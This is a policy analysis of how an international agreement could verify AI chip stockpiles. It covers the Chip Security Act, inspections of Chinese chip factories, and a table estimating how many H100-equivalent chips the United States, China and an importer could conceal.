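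The March version of the Chip Security Act doesn't require tracking technology, though supporters often describe the bill as a location-tracking law. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the Commerce Department could accept companies' existing security practices and waive some of the rules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a passage listing periodic on-site audits as one acceptable method, and objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because predictable audits would give an owner time to bring chips back. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

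The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that some form of tracking is practical, but not that it would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

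The bill could help the United States count chips in other countries and reduce future uncertainty about smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion. But the passage that Rehman quotes applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it wouldn't help other countries count the chips that stay in the United States. The Commerce Department would control the process, so other parties to an agreement would need separate access to the evidence.

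### Watching the factories

A state that makes its own chips could still build up a hidden stock after making a complete baseline declaration. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend registering, inspecting and continuously monitoring the main production plants. They also recommend tracking important equipment such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Tracking those machines would do less to limit Chinese production, because SMIC has made Huawei's chips with older equipment.

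Inspectors at a SMIC plant would first need to know how many wafers went to each product. At SMIC's expected 2026 capacity, secretly moving 1% of advanced production to Ascends would involve about 600 wafers a month, enough for about 77,000 H100e a year. Someone inside the plant could easily count these wafers, but foreign analysts couldn't detect the change.

Inspectors would also have to verify how many dies worked. Suppose a plant makes 2 million Ascend dies and reports that 40% failed, which leaves 1.2 million working dies, enough for 600,000 Huawei 910Cs. If only 30% really failed, the plant has another 200,000 working dies, enough for 77,000 H100e, even though the wafer count was correct. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the tests and the destruction of rejected dies.

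Foreign companies' records would cover part of China's past production. TSMC could report how many Ascend dies it made, and the memory makers how much HBM they shipped to China. But these records wouldn't show how many dies SMIC made or how many of the foreign parts Huawei still has. The memory that Samsung reportedly shipped to China in December 2024 would have been enough for about 600,000 H100e, which is more than China's central margin. Huawei has probably used some of it. A baseline declaration would therefore have to include unused dies and memory as well as finished chips.

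China would have good reasons to refuse such access. Inspectors would learn how well SMIC's equipment works and how many of its dies fail, which foreign governments could use to design more effective export controls. The defence package is also expected to include the Match Act, which would tighten restrictions on selling chipmaking tools to China and require American permission to maintain some existing ones. These controls may limit how many chips China can make, but they wouldn't reveal how many it has made, and they could make China less willing to admit inspectors.

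### The margin left for each state

The table compares the earlier margins, in H100e, with those that might remain after better records and inspections. The third column assumes that inspectors can trace each state's foreign-made chips, including smuggled ones, to within 1%, but that estimates of Chinese production don't improve. The last column shows how many more chips a state could hide if it falsely claimed that 7% of its stock had failed before the agreement and inspectors accepted the claim.

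| State | Margin from public information | With records and a baseline | False claims of old failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer with $10 billion of chips | 90,000 | 5,000 | 36,000 |
| China | 500,000 | 340,000 | 140,000 |
| United States | 3.2 million | 160,000 | 1.1 million |

The importer's margin falls by about 94%, because nearly all of it came from uncertainty about prices. Once inspectors have the sellers' records, the state's main ways to hide chips are smuggling them, falsely reporting them as re-exported and falsely claiming that they have failed. Inspectors could check a re-export claim by looking for the chip's serial number in the country that supposedly received it.

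The American margin also becomes much smaller, but only if American companies open their records. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers could confirm part of what those companies reported, though this outside evidence may weaken as Nvidia, Google and Amazon send more packaging work to Amkor and Intel, which are also American. Past chip failures could leave a larger gap than errors in the sales records, so maintenance logs and scrap records would matter more for the United States than for either of the other two.

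Sellers' ledgers alone would barely narrow the margin for China. Removing the uncertainty about legal imports would reduce the combined error only from about 510,000 to 505,000 H100e.

Counting the smuggled chips would depend largely on other countries' declarations. If inspectors knew the serial number of every Nvidia chip and had found all those outside China, the number still missing would be the most that could have been smuggled in. But the rest of the world has about 18 million H100e. If inspectors couldn't find 1% of them, those 180,000 H100e might be in China, and the margin for China would be about 390,000 H100e instead of 340,000. If 7% had failed and left no record, the missing chips would amount to about 1.3 million H100e, twice the median smuggling estimate. Poor scrap records in the United States would make it harder to count the chips in China.

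Most of China's remaining margin comes from its own production. If Huawei, SMIC and the smaller Chinese designers opened their records and inspectors could establish past output to within 10%, that part of the error would fall from 344,000 to about 90,000 H100e. This would require China to reveal the information it has most reason to protect, and inspectors would have few independent records to check it against.

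Domestic production may also become a larger share of China's new supply. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, and that another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. With fewer legal imports, more of China's new chips would come from smugglers and its own factories, the sources that foreign sales records cover least. If SMIC secretly used 1% of its advanced capacity each year to make Ascends, it could add another 344,000 H100e to a hidden stock in about four and a half years.
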